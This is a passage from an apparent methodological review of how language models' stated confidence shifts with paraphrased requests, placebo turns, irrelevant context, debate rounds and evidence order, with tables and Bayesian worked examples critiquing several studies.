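Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence while keeping each answer fixed. Their original request was for the probability that the answer was true. In one alternative, they asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was correct. In the other, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted the response from the maximum. The table compares each alternative with the original request.

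| Model | New request | Average change, in points | Moved at least 20 points | Crossed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability correct | 8.4 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability incorrect | 4.3 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability correct | 5.3 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability incorrect | 6.6 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

Each model answered 99 questions, so the difference between 4.0% and 9.1% is only five answers. The reversed request moved DeepSeek's figures less than the plain paraphrase did, so the reversal didn't cause most of the change. Random variation may account for part of it, especially for Sonnet, which ran at its provider's default temperature. The average changes in the table are about as large as those between identical requests in three of Jhang's set-ups.

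Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, reports a more reassuring result for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale used two wordings, telling the models either to rate their confidence in the answer or to give a confidence score with it. On 100 factual questions, the confidence figures from the two wordings correlated at 0.85 and 0.88 without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with it. Kale concludes that the figures are reasonably stable.

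Stated confidence can still cross a threshold often when correlations are this high. A correlation measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line, so a constant gap between them doesn't affect it. If the second wording lowered every figure by ten points, the correlation would be exactly 1, but every answer from 80% up to just below 90% would fall below an 80% threshold.

Scatter can also move answers across a threshold. Suppose confidence has a roughly bell-shaped distribution across questions under both wordings, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. With a correlation of 0.86 between the two wordings, an answer's confidence would move up or down by about four points on average, and about 10% of answers would cross a threshold of 80%. About 17% would cross a threshold of 70%, which is in the middle of the distribution.

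A few extreme answers can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose a model gives ten of 100 answers a confidence of 10% under both wordings. It gives each of the other 90 either 85% or 95%, at random and independently for each wording. The correlation is about 0.96, but 45 answers cross a 90% threshold when the wording changes. Real confidence figures also cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses on the 0-to-100 scale.

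Kale's correlations are evidence that the two wordings rank the answers similarly, but they don't show how many decisions would change. The model also gave its answer and confidence in a single reply, so its answers may have differed between the two wordings. A tester who cares about a threshold should hold the answer fixed and count how often rewording moves the confidence across that threshold.

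### When the wording carries evidence

Rewording a piece of evidence can change its strength. In most of Jhang's set-ups, a sentence that introduced a new fact with "Someone said that" produced less movement than the same sentence beginning with "Here is something else you learned".

Bayes' rule supports a smaller rise in confidence when a fact is reported secondhand. Suppose a fact has a probability of 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that an acquaintance would report the fact with probability 0.9 if it holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. The report then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Starting from 50%, learning the fact should raise confidence in the claim to 80%, but hearing the report should raise it only to 65%.

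In this calculation, hearsay weakens the evidence but can't reverse it, provided that the acquaintance is more likely to report the fact when it is true than when it is false. Yet the share of updates in the wrong direction rose in all seven set-ups that ran on local machines or through command-line tools. It rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang concludes that hearsay affects the direction of updates as well as their size. Some of the extra reversals may be due to noise, which reverses a small update more easily than a large one.

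The discount also depended on whether the evidence was for or against the claim. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average fall after weakening evidence shrank from 24.7 to 16.5 points, while the average rise after strengthening evidence shrank only from 25.9 to 23.3. For OLMo-2, a much smaller model, the rise shrank from 14.4 to 4.7 points, but the fall stayed at about 26. The experiment can't show how large either discount should have been, because the unnamed speaker's reliability is unknown.

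A paraphrase used in an invariance test must not add or remove a source. "The plaque gives 1893" and "I heard that the plaque gives 1893" provide different evidence. A two-way entailment check should reject this pair, because someone can hear that a plaque gives a date when it doesn't.

### Agreement across wordings as a confidence score

Some researchers use rewording to produce a confidence figure, rather than to test whether the figure changes. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of closed-source models from several rephrased versions of a question. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies methods that compare responses to repeated or altered prompts as "sampling-based", separately from methods that ask the model for its confidence.

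Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs*, base such a score explicitly on metamorphic relations. A model classifies a text, for example as biased or unbiased, and then classifies three altered versions. One switches between active and passive voice, one uses a double negation and one replaces words with synonyms. If three of the four versions get the label "biased", the score for that label is 75%. The versions can also have different weights:

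score for a label = total weight of the versions that receive it / total weight of all versions

The researchers choose the weights, and the score each label needs to be chosen, by searching for the values that give the highest accuracy on labeled training data. The method improved the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B by about 5%, 9% and 11%. Some of the gain may come from fitting to labeled examples, which the models' original labels did not use. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that labels with a score of 75% are right 75% of the time.

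Like any metamorphic test, the method depends on the quality of its transformations. One published example of double negation changes "strongly criticized" to "didn't weakly criticize". The second phrase is also true of someone who didn't criticize at all, so the change alters the meaning of the text, and a different label could be correct.

Like agreement among repeated samples, agreement across wordings can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A tester also can't use this score to check invariance under rewording, since the score already measures that invariance. Xia and colleagues left agreement-based methods out of their comparison for a similar reason.

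A tester can, however, compare the model's stated confidence with how often its answers agree. Suppose the model answers four equivalent versions of the canal question, giving 1893 three times and 1892 once, each with 95% confidence. The canal opened in only one year, so at most three of the four answers can be right. One question isn't enough to establish overconfidence, but the same limit applies across many questions. If each question has a single right answer, the average share of right answers can't exceed the average share of answers that match the most common one for their question. If the model's average stated confidence is higher than that, the model is overconfident on those questions, whatever the right answers are.

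## Making the conversation longer without adding information

A tester can make the conversation longer without changing the question, the answer or the request for confidence. The coffee remark only adds length. Other ways of adding length also change how much the model reasons, which affects what the tester can require.

A placebo turn is an added exchange that contains no information about the answer, like the one about coffee. A request to elaborate, such as "Can you explain that step by step?", brings in no outside evidence either, but the model's explanation may reveal a mistake or add a supporting fact. Unrelated material placed before the question, such as a document on another topic, can change the model's reasoning and answer as well as its confidence, because the model processes it before answering.

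| Added material | Effect on reasoning | What the tester can require |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo turn | None intended | The same confidence in the same answer |
| Request to elaborate | Prompts more of it | No average drift |
| Unrelated material before the question | Often shortens it | The same confidence in identical reasoning |

### An empty hint in a guessing game

Zhang and colleagues ran their placebo experiment on two guessing games, one about objects and one about cities. They prepared the dialogues in advance, using a second model that knew the secret and gave a useful hint at every turn. At a given turn, the tested model guessed the answer and reported its confidence under three conditions:

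- after the dialogue up to the previous turn
- after the same dialogue plus the real hint from this turn
- after the same dialogue plus a placebo instead of the real hint

The placebos were questions with obvious answers, such as whether the city has roads in the city game, or whether the thing is what it is in the object game.

The four models were the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. The researchers measured stated confidence with and without step-by-step reasoning first, and compared it with agreement among samples, P(True) and a new measure, P(Sufficient). For P(Sufficient), they showed the model its guess and asked whether the hints so far were enough to conclude that this was the only correct answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "yes". P(Sufficient) should be low when an early guess happens to be right but the hints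 still fit a dozen other cities.

Of the 40 combinations of model, game and method, 27 showed a statistically significant change after real hints and 18 after placebos. If placebos had no effect, about two of the 40 would be significant by chance. The table averages the published changes over the four models and both games.

| Method | Change after placebo, in points | Change after real hint, in points |
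|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| P(True) | +0.9 | +7.3 |
| P(Sufficient) | −7.3 | +8.1 |

Stated confidence therefore doesn't generally rise just because the conversation gets longer. However, the averages combine increases and decreases that partly cancel out. Across the 16 combinations for stated confidence, the change after a placebo ranged from −5.3 to +3.4 points, with an average absolute change of 2.4 points. Averaging obscures more for P(True), which rose by 5.6 points after placebos in the city game and fell by 3.9 in the object game.

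Stated confidence also responded little to real hints, so a small change after placebos is less reassuring. The models typically reported 70% to 90% confidence when only 13% to 34% of their guesses were right, and in one case a real hint lowered average confidence by 9.3 points.

P(Sufficient) separates real hints from placebos most clearly. Its score falls after a placebo, which Zhang and colleagues count as a strength because it penalizes useless turns. By the standard of invariance, the fall is a fault, because a hint that rules out no cities leaves the earlier hints exactly as sufficient as they were. For Llama 70B in the city game, the score fell from 14.3% to 3.0%, cutting the odds by a factor of more than five. Some of this drop may come from changed guesses, since the model guessed again in each condition.

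New guesses also complicate the directional half of the test. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence to rise as hints accumulate, but a perfectly rational guesser would sometimes become less confident. Suppose it gives Bogor 40% and three other cities 20% each, and the next hint reveals whether the city is Bogor. If it is, confidence rises to 100%. If it isn't, confidence in the best remaining guess is only 33%. Confidence in the best guess therefore rises from 40% to 60% on average, even though it falls in six games out of ten. Confidence in a fixed answer does not tend to rise in this way.

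### Calibration by turn, and the same hints in fewer words

Dialogues differ in length, so Zhang and colleagues measure a turn's position as a fraction of the whole. Turn 4 of 8 is at 0.5. They sort all turns into B groups by this fraction and compute

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy − average confidence|

where the sum runs over the groups. In the two guessing games, InfoECE was between 48 and 75 points for stated confidence and between 5 and 46 for P(Sufficient). The lowest figure belongs to Llama 70B in the city game, where P(Sufficient) reacted so strongly to placebos. Good calibration at each stage of a dialogue evidently doesn't guarantee that a score ignores empty turns. InfoECE also groups guesses by their position and not by their confidence, so, like ordinary ECE, it can be zero for a score that doesn't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones.

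The researchers also replaced the dialogues with brief summaries of the same hints. Accuracy changed little, but in the city game Llama 8B's stated confidence fell from 87.3% to 72.8%, while Llama 70B's rose from 80.6% to 87.7%. Both changes are larger than any that a placebo produced in stated confidence. The summaries may have lost some detail, and the models guessed again, but for these two models the layout of the information still affected stated confidence more than one extra turn did.

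### Asking the model to elaborate

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether more recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) change their confidence as they build on their own earlier replies. In condition A, the model got each question once in a new chat. Condition B added four follow-up prompts, such as requests for more detail or for the reasons behind the answer. In condition C, the model got the same question five times in separate new chats, which measures how much confidence varies without any conversation.

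The results for condition B cover 15 questions per model: five factual, five technical and five open-ended. From the first turn to the fifth, average confidence changed by −0.032 for Claude, +0.001 for Gemini and +0.007 for GPT-5.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. In condition C, the changes were −0.004, +0.002 and −0.006. Only Claude's drop in condition B was statistically significant. It came almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, where confidence fell by 9.4 percentage points, from about 87% to 78%.

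Those questions have no single correct answer, so it isn't clear what the model was 87% sure of. One of the follow-up prompts also asks the model what it is most and least confident about. This invites doubt, so a drop in confidence afterward may not be caused by the elaboration itself. It is also unclear how the study obtained confidence figures for both the first and fifth turns, since it attributes them to replies to this prompt, which appears only once in each conversation.

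For GPT-5.2, the published standard deviation gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +1.6 points, well inside a five-point margin. Gemini's interval is narrower. Both models would pass an equivalence test, but mostly on factual and technical questions, where confidence was between 98% and 100% and could hardly change. Claude's interval runs from −5.5 to −0.9 points, which doesn't establish equivalence.

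Harshavardhan makes the stronger claim that conversation suppresses a natural improvement in calibration. Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 over the repetitions in condition C, but went from 0.331 to 0.333 in condition B. The drop in condition C can't be a natural improvement, because Gemini had no access to its earlier chats. "Turn 2" is just another independent sample of the same behavior, so it should have the same expected error as "turn 1".

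The error also dropped after the first chat for the other two models, from 0.292 to 0.055 for Claude and from 0.354 to 0.123 for GPT-5.2. A more likely explanation is that the scoring differed between the first chat and the rest. If a grader marked all five open-ended answers wrong while Gemini reported nearly 100% confidence on every answer, the error would be about 5/15, or 0.333, very close to the figure for the first chat. The error would fall to almost zero if the grader accepted those answers in later chats or left them out.

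Gemini's error in condition B also varied over the five turns (0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333), although the paper describes it as flat. For GPT-5.2, the error rose from 0.355 to 0.629 while average confidence moved by less than a point, so nearly all of the increase must come from the accuracy scores. A reply that adds detail may not restate the answer, and a grader could easily mark it wrong. The small confidence drifts are the study's usable result, but the replies need regrading before anyone relies on the calibration figures.

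### Identical reasoning after unrelated text

Unrelated text before the question can make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, clearly marked as old data, before olympiad mathematics problems. All five models they tested wrote shorter reasoning, and their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Most of the reduction in reasoning came after the model first reached a candidate answer, when it would normally check its work.

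Lower confidence would be justified if the added context made the answers worse, so Rodionov and colleagues held the reasoning fixed. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written for 500 mathematics problems, removed the last 64 tokens, and inserted a request to choose one of ten confidence labels. They then placed the same reasoning after different contexts. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the highest label, "Almost certain".

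| Where the model wrote the reasoning | Judged alone | After 128 unrelated tokens | After unrelated turns | After 16,000 unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| After long unrelated text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% | 85.4% |

This is the clearest evidence that irrelevant length alone can raise stated confidence. The problem and the reasoning were identical across each row, and the model always chose its most probable label, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The reasoning the model wrote after long unrelated text contained fewer checks, and the model was less often almost certain about it when judging the reasoning alone. But a user would see each piece of reasoning judged in the setting where it was written. There, the less thorough reasoning got the top label 85.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the more thorough reasoning.

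The change is smaller in percentage points. The model nearly always chose one of the top two labels, which stand for 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. If each label is treated as the midpoint of its range, the rise from 62.0% to 90.4% is an average increase of about 2.8 points. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly answered 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which adds less than a tenth of a point to the average. Confidence rose in both formats, but a tester with a five-point tolerance would not have noticed. The guidebook writer would not have noticed either, because both labels are above her 80% threshold.

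### Two debaters who both expect to win

Each round of a debate adds arguments to the record, but the two sides' average chance of winning stays at 50% because exactly one side wins. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy questions in three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The two sides' stated chances should sum to 100%, and checking this doesn't require deciding who won.

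| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with confidence of 75% or higher. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is too strong for any single debate because the two sides had different information. Each reported its confidence after its own latest speech but before seeing the opponent's.

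Suppose there are three equally common kinds of debate: one that side A always wins, one that side B always wins, and one that is even. If neither side can distinguish its certain wins from the even debates, each should say 75% in both. Each side is then perfectly calibrated, even though both say 75% in the even debates, which are a third of the total. Calibrated sides can't both say 75% in more than a third of debates, so 61.7% is far too high. The averages are even stronger evidence of miscalibration, because across many debates the two sides' calibrated probabilities must average 50%, whatever each side knows.

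The rise over the rounds reflects more than length, because each round adds arguments from both the model and its opponent. A model could reasonably become more confident in a debate that is going well, but confidence can't reasonably rise on average across both sides. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, the rise shrank to about 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 in most other settings. This suggests that much of the rise comes from models attending to their own side.

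### When longer also means more argument

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger shifts. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. After reading political texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 27.2% of cases on survey questions about subjects such as gun control.

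These figures don't isolate the effect of length. In the discussions, another model argues for the opposite position in every round, so ten rounds contain more argument than two. In the reading experiment, the researchers compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of text from works such as *The Conservative Mind*, and a longer extract contains more of the author's argument. One would expect a reader who responds to arguments to move somewhat toward a well-argued position. The study also measures which side a model takes, or how strongly it agrees, not its confidence that a factual answer is right.

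Geng and colleagues tried to separate information from context by masking the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, up to 200 at a time. The masking had no consistent effect on the shifts, so they conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information about the topic. But the remaining sentences still convey the author's outlook. A better control for length would be the same number of tokens of text with no political content, such as the Shakespeare that Rodionov and colleagues used.

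Long contexts that contain real evidence can also lower confidence. In *Last Step Matters*, agents' average stated confidence on long tasks fell from 77.1% halfway through to 65.0% at the end. The agents were still overconfident, but the drop was in the right direction, and calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Like the political reading, these tasks don't test the effect of added length alone, because agents see the results of their actions along the way.

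### Why confidence might move

Placebo turns left average stated confidence almost unchanged, and Claude became less confident when asked to elaborate, so these results don't fit a simple rule that more text produces more confidence. Harshavardhan suggests that repeating a claim may make it seem better supported, that confident earlier replies may make later ones confident too, and that models may have learned from people to hedge as they elaborate. Together, these explanations could account for either a rise or a fall in confidence, so they don't predict which will happen.

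A more specific explanation is that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran asked eight models for their confidence and later asked them to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know." On average, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below some confidence cutoff, its confidence would predict withholding almost perfectly, but not correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token likelihood could predict. In the four models without extended reasoning, when confidence was expressed as a label, the remaining part still predicted whether the model would answer or withhold, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its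 median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the cutoff explanation, but it doesn't rule out every version, because likelihood is an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer.

Evidence from the model's internal state is consistent with this. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier that read the state just after the answer, before the request to choose, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94. A similar classifier for correctness reached only about 0.66. Zhao and colleagues found that the components that inflate stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

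Commitment would explain the debates, where each speech defends the model's own side. It also fits another result from Rodionov and colleagues. When they let Qwen3-32B continue nearly finished reasoning for 64 tokens, it stopped in 21% of cases when the problem stood alone and in 46% after 16,000 unrelated tokens. It also used fewer words that often introduce a further check, such as "wait" and "alternatively". The same irrelevant text made the model more likely to stop reasoning and more confident, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Kumaran's experiments didn't vary the length of a conversation, and Claude's fall in confidence after elaborating is hard to explain by commitment alone.

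*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that models compute stated confidence while they answer, store it near the answer and retrieve it when asked. If later turns don't interfere with the retrieval, a remark about coffee should have little effect. But instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to the same paper. Such models would look stable after a placebo even if the retrieval worked badly.

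The mostly positive Martingale Scores of He and colleagues suggest that reasoning could also entrench whatever the model believed at the start. With step-by-step reasoning, the average score was lower on forecasts (0.037) and on decisions about academic papers (0.086) than on the forum claims (0.103). Even a small effect per step can accumulate, so with a slope of 0.037, two forecasts that start 40 points apart would be about 48 points apart after five steps. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

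If length raised confidence in everything, answers that started at 30% would rise along with those that started at 80%, whereas if reasoning entrenched the starting belief, the low ones would fall. A tester can distinguish these effects by plotting the change in confidence against the starting confidence, provided that the questions cover a wide range and the starting figure comes from separate runs, which keeps its random variation from distorting the slope. This comparison wasn't possible in the self-anchoring study, because most of the answers started near 100%.

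## Presenting the same evidence in a different order

A tester can also keep the length of a conversation the same and change only the sequence of the facts in it. Suppose the guidebook writer has two pieces of evidence about the canal. Her friend remembers 1893, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, but a travel website gives 1892. Suppose the website would do that with probability 0.1 if 1893 is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If the model starts at 70%, Bayes' rule requires these figures:

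| Sequence | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, then website | 70% | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| Website, then friend | 70% | 36.8% | 63.6% |

The figures in the middle differ because the model has different evidence at that point. The final figures are the same because multiplying the odds by 3 and by 1/4 gives the same result in either order.

The items don't have to be independent. The friend's old job piloting boats through the canal has a ratio of 1 by itself, but it might raise the ratio of the friend's report from 3 to 6. If the report comes first, it contributes a factor of 3 and the job then contributes a factor of 2. The product is 6 either way, because the joint probability of two facts doesn't depend on which one we consider first.

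All of this assumes that the sequence carries no information. Exchangeable items meet this condition. For n items e₁, …, eₙ and any reordering σ, exchangeability means

P(e₁, …, eₙ | H) = P(e_σ(1), …, e_σ(n) | H)

where H is the claim that the answer is right, and the same equality must hold given not H. The results of patients in a randomized trial are a standard example. A weaker condition is enough for the invariance test. People may usually mention friends before websites, but the sequence is still uninformative if they do so equally often whether the date is right or wrong.

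### When the sequence is evidence

Some messages replace earlier ones. If the friend writes "1893" and then "sorry, I checked, it was 1892", reversing the messages changes which year they support. Order also matters when it shows the sequence of events, since a rash that appears after a patient takes a drug is better evidence of a side effect than one that appears before. A tester can still shuffle sentences about dated events, because the dates preserve the chronology.

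What a speaker mentions first can be informative too. Suppose the writer has seen other sources, and puts her friend's report first in 80% of cases when the date is right but only 50% when it is wrong. Seeing the report first then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which justifies raising confidence in the date from 63.6% to 73.7%. To rule this out, the tester can shuffle the items at random and tell the model that their order carries no information.

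### Primacy, recency and discounting

People often fail this test because their judgments depend on the order of the evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn showed that a sequence of evidence can produce primacy, where people give too much weight to early items, or recency, where they give too much to late ones. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews this research and cites a later study in which people often gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome.

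Language models don't all err in the same direction either. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models one document supporting their answer and one opposing it, and found that they changed the answer less often when the supporting document came first. That is primacy, though in answers and not in stated confidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) instead fits a rule that favors the later message. In terms of log-odds, the rule is

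new log-odds = (1 + a) × old log-odds + the message's own contribution

For a Bayesian, a is zero. When a is negative, each new message makes the model discount everything it had concluded so far, so earlier messages are discounted more often than later ones. With a = −0.2, the canal evidence would leave the model at 51% if the website came last and 63% if the friend did. The 63% is nearly correct, but only because the discounts on the starting confidence and on the website almost cancel out.

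### One finding in four positions

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how much the position of a single item affects the probability models give for a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain line of cancer cells. Each prompt contained ten experimental results. One was strong, relevant support for the hypothesis, placed at position 1, 4, 7 or 10. The others were neutral padding, the same nine results in the same order each time.

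They measured belief in decibans, a unit that I. J. Good and Alan Turing introduced for weighing evidence as it arrives. A probability in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its odds, so 50% is 0 decibans and odds of 10 to 1 are 10 decibans. The friend's report about the canal, with a ratio of 3, adds 4.8 decibans.

The table gives the belief when the supporting result came first, minus the average belief when it came at the three later positions. The last column converts this difference into probability for a model that would otherwise report 50%. The models include Qwen3, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and Ibis0, three versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give calibrated probabilities.

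| Model | First-position bias, in decibans | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
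| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

The average effects are small. Only the classifier exceeds five points, and it outputs a probability directly instead of writing one, so its figure isn't stated confidence. Among the models that write a number, the largest bias is four points.

Writing out reasoning first lowered the bias toward the first position by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0, or nearly three percentage points at a confidence of 50%. Igoe and colleagues describe this as a reduction in bias, which is true of Qwen3. In Ibis0, reasoning turned a slight preference for the first position into a somewhat larger preference for later ones. Reasoning seems to have moved weight toward later items, which helps only if the model was giving them too little.

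Signed averages like these can hide the effect of position on individual hypotheses. GPT-5.6 Sol's average shift is almost zero, but the width of its interval implies that shifts across the 768 hypotheses have a standard deviation of about 3.7 decibans, and a shift of that size would move a stated confidence of 50% to 70%. Some of this spread may be the noise floor, and a few extreme replies could account for much of it.

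A tester who tried only the first and last positions would also have missed the effect in Ibis0 without reasoning. There, the supporting result raised belief about as much at position 10 as at position 1, but less in between.

### Telling order from position

This experiment measures the effect of position in the context, although Igoe and colleagues describe it as a test of order. Only one item carried evidence, so its order relative to other evidence could not vary. When a tester swaps the friend and the website, both the position of each item and their order change.

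To separate the two effects, the tester can present each item alone at each position, with padding in the remaining places. Suppose both items count for 10% more at the first position than at the last. The friend's report is worth +4.8 decibans and the website −6.0, so swapping them should change the final belief by about 1.1 decibans through position alone. If the swap changes it by 3, then, apart from noise, the other 1.9 must come from how the model reads one item in light of the other.

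This calculation assumes that the effects of separate items add up. Igoe and colleagues tested that assumption by pairing a supporting result with an opposing one of equal size and averaging over both orders. The pair's effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, but by 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The calculation would therefore be reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol but useless for Qwen3 without reasoning.

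With an open-weight model, researchers can use a more direct method, which is to change the position number the model attaches to each token without changing the text. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, using examples whose order carried no information. When they restarted the numbering at each example, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of about 21. When they made the first example special, so that position was informative, the same change raised the model's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome) from 0.12 to 0.66. Removing sensitivity to position is therefore a mistake when the order carries information.

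In a conversation, the model may reply between items, and as *BayesBench* (2026) notes, those replies stay in the context. If the friend's date comes first, the model may write that 1893 looks very likely, and that sentence is still there when the website's date arrives. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that two models completed fewer tasks when an ambiguous version of the request came before the clarified one than when it came after, although both orders gave them equivalent information. An early commitment could explain this, but the paper warns that recency could also contribute. A tester can remove the effect of the replies by putting both items in one message, or by inserting the same neutral acknowledgment after each item in both branches.

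### Twenty observations, one at a time

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared a language model with a method that cannot be sensitive to order. They revealed the same 20 points on an unknown curve one at a time, and after each one asked the model to predict the curve's height at 41 places. The points came in three orders: most informative first, least informative first, and random. The comparison method was a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that estimates a smooth curve and its uncertainty from the points observed so far. With fixed settings, its result depends only on which points it has, so it reached the same final state in all three orders, while the language model's final state varied with the order.

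The confidence measured was the probability of the tokens in each predicted number, not stated confidence. It tended to fall and then recover, and it reached its lowest value sooner when the informative points came first. Lei and Cooper treat this dip as a sign that the model was revising its beliefs in a way the evidence alone doesn't explain.

But neither the dip nor its timing violates order invariance. Midway through, different sequences have revealed different points, so confidence can differ, just as the canal evidence gives 87.5% or 36.8% after one item, depending on which item comes first. A rational observer can also become less confident when a third point doesn't fit the straight line suggested by the first two. The Gaussian process can't do this with its settings fixed, because its uncertainty depends on where the points are and not on their heights. The evidence that the language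 model violates order invariance is that its final state differed between sequences after it had seen all 20 points.

### Martingale tests of in-context learning

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had already used exchangeability to test whether language models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. They imagine a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company has a model generate the missing results one by one. Before generating any, the model should predict the same chance of recovery for patient 51 as for patient 100, because the patients are exchangeable. If its prediction for patient 100 changes on average after it generates results for the patients in between, the model has treated those generated results as new evidence.

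Under the martingale property, a model's predictions stay the same on average after it adds samples it generated itself to the observed data. Exchangeability implies this property, so a model that violates it can't be treating the data as exchangeable. Falck and colleagues tested it on simple random sequences with Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 observed coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but they failed more often when they generated 100. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

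Chlon and colleagues take the violations as given and examine how much they increase log loss. They prove that the average log loss over all orderings equals the log loss of the averaged prediction plus a term that is never negative. On 1,200 exam questions, reordering the worked examples in the prompt moved Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the right answer by a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Averaging over 16 orderings improved log loss by only 0.0023. With retrieved passages of evidence, the added term was 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0098 for Llama 3.1 8B, so its size depends heavily on the model and the task.

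Reordering evidence can change the decision of someone who relies on a threshold, even when it barely affects log loss. If one sequence gives 78% and the other 82%, and the correct probability is 80%, either answer raises the expected log loss by only about 0.001. But the guidebook writer would check the date at 78% and print it unchecked at 82%.

### Asking for probabilities in a different order

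The tester can also keep the evidence the same and change the order of the questions. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the probability that each person was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had performed surgery. The models also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before both of these estimates or after them.

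Claude gave a final probability of 100% in all 210 sessions when the estimates came first, and a median of 95% when they came last. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, and smallest for people who had done the same task in an earlier study. In a second experiment, about pilots and flight attendants, the order affected both models but not people.

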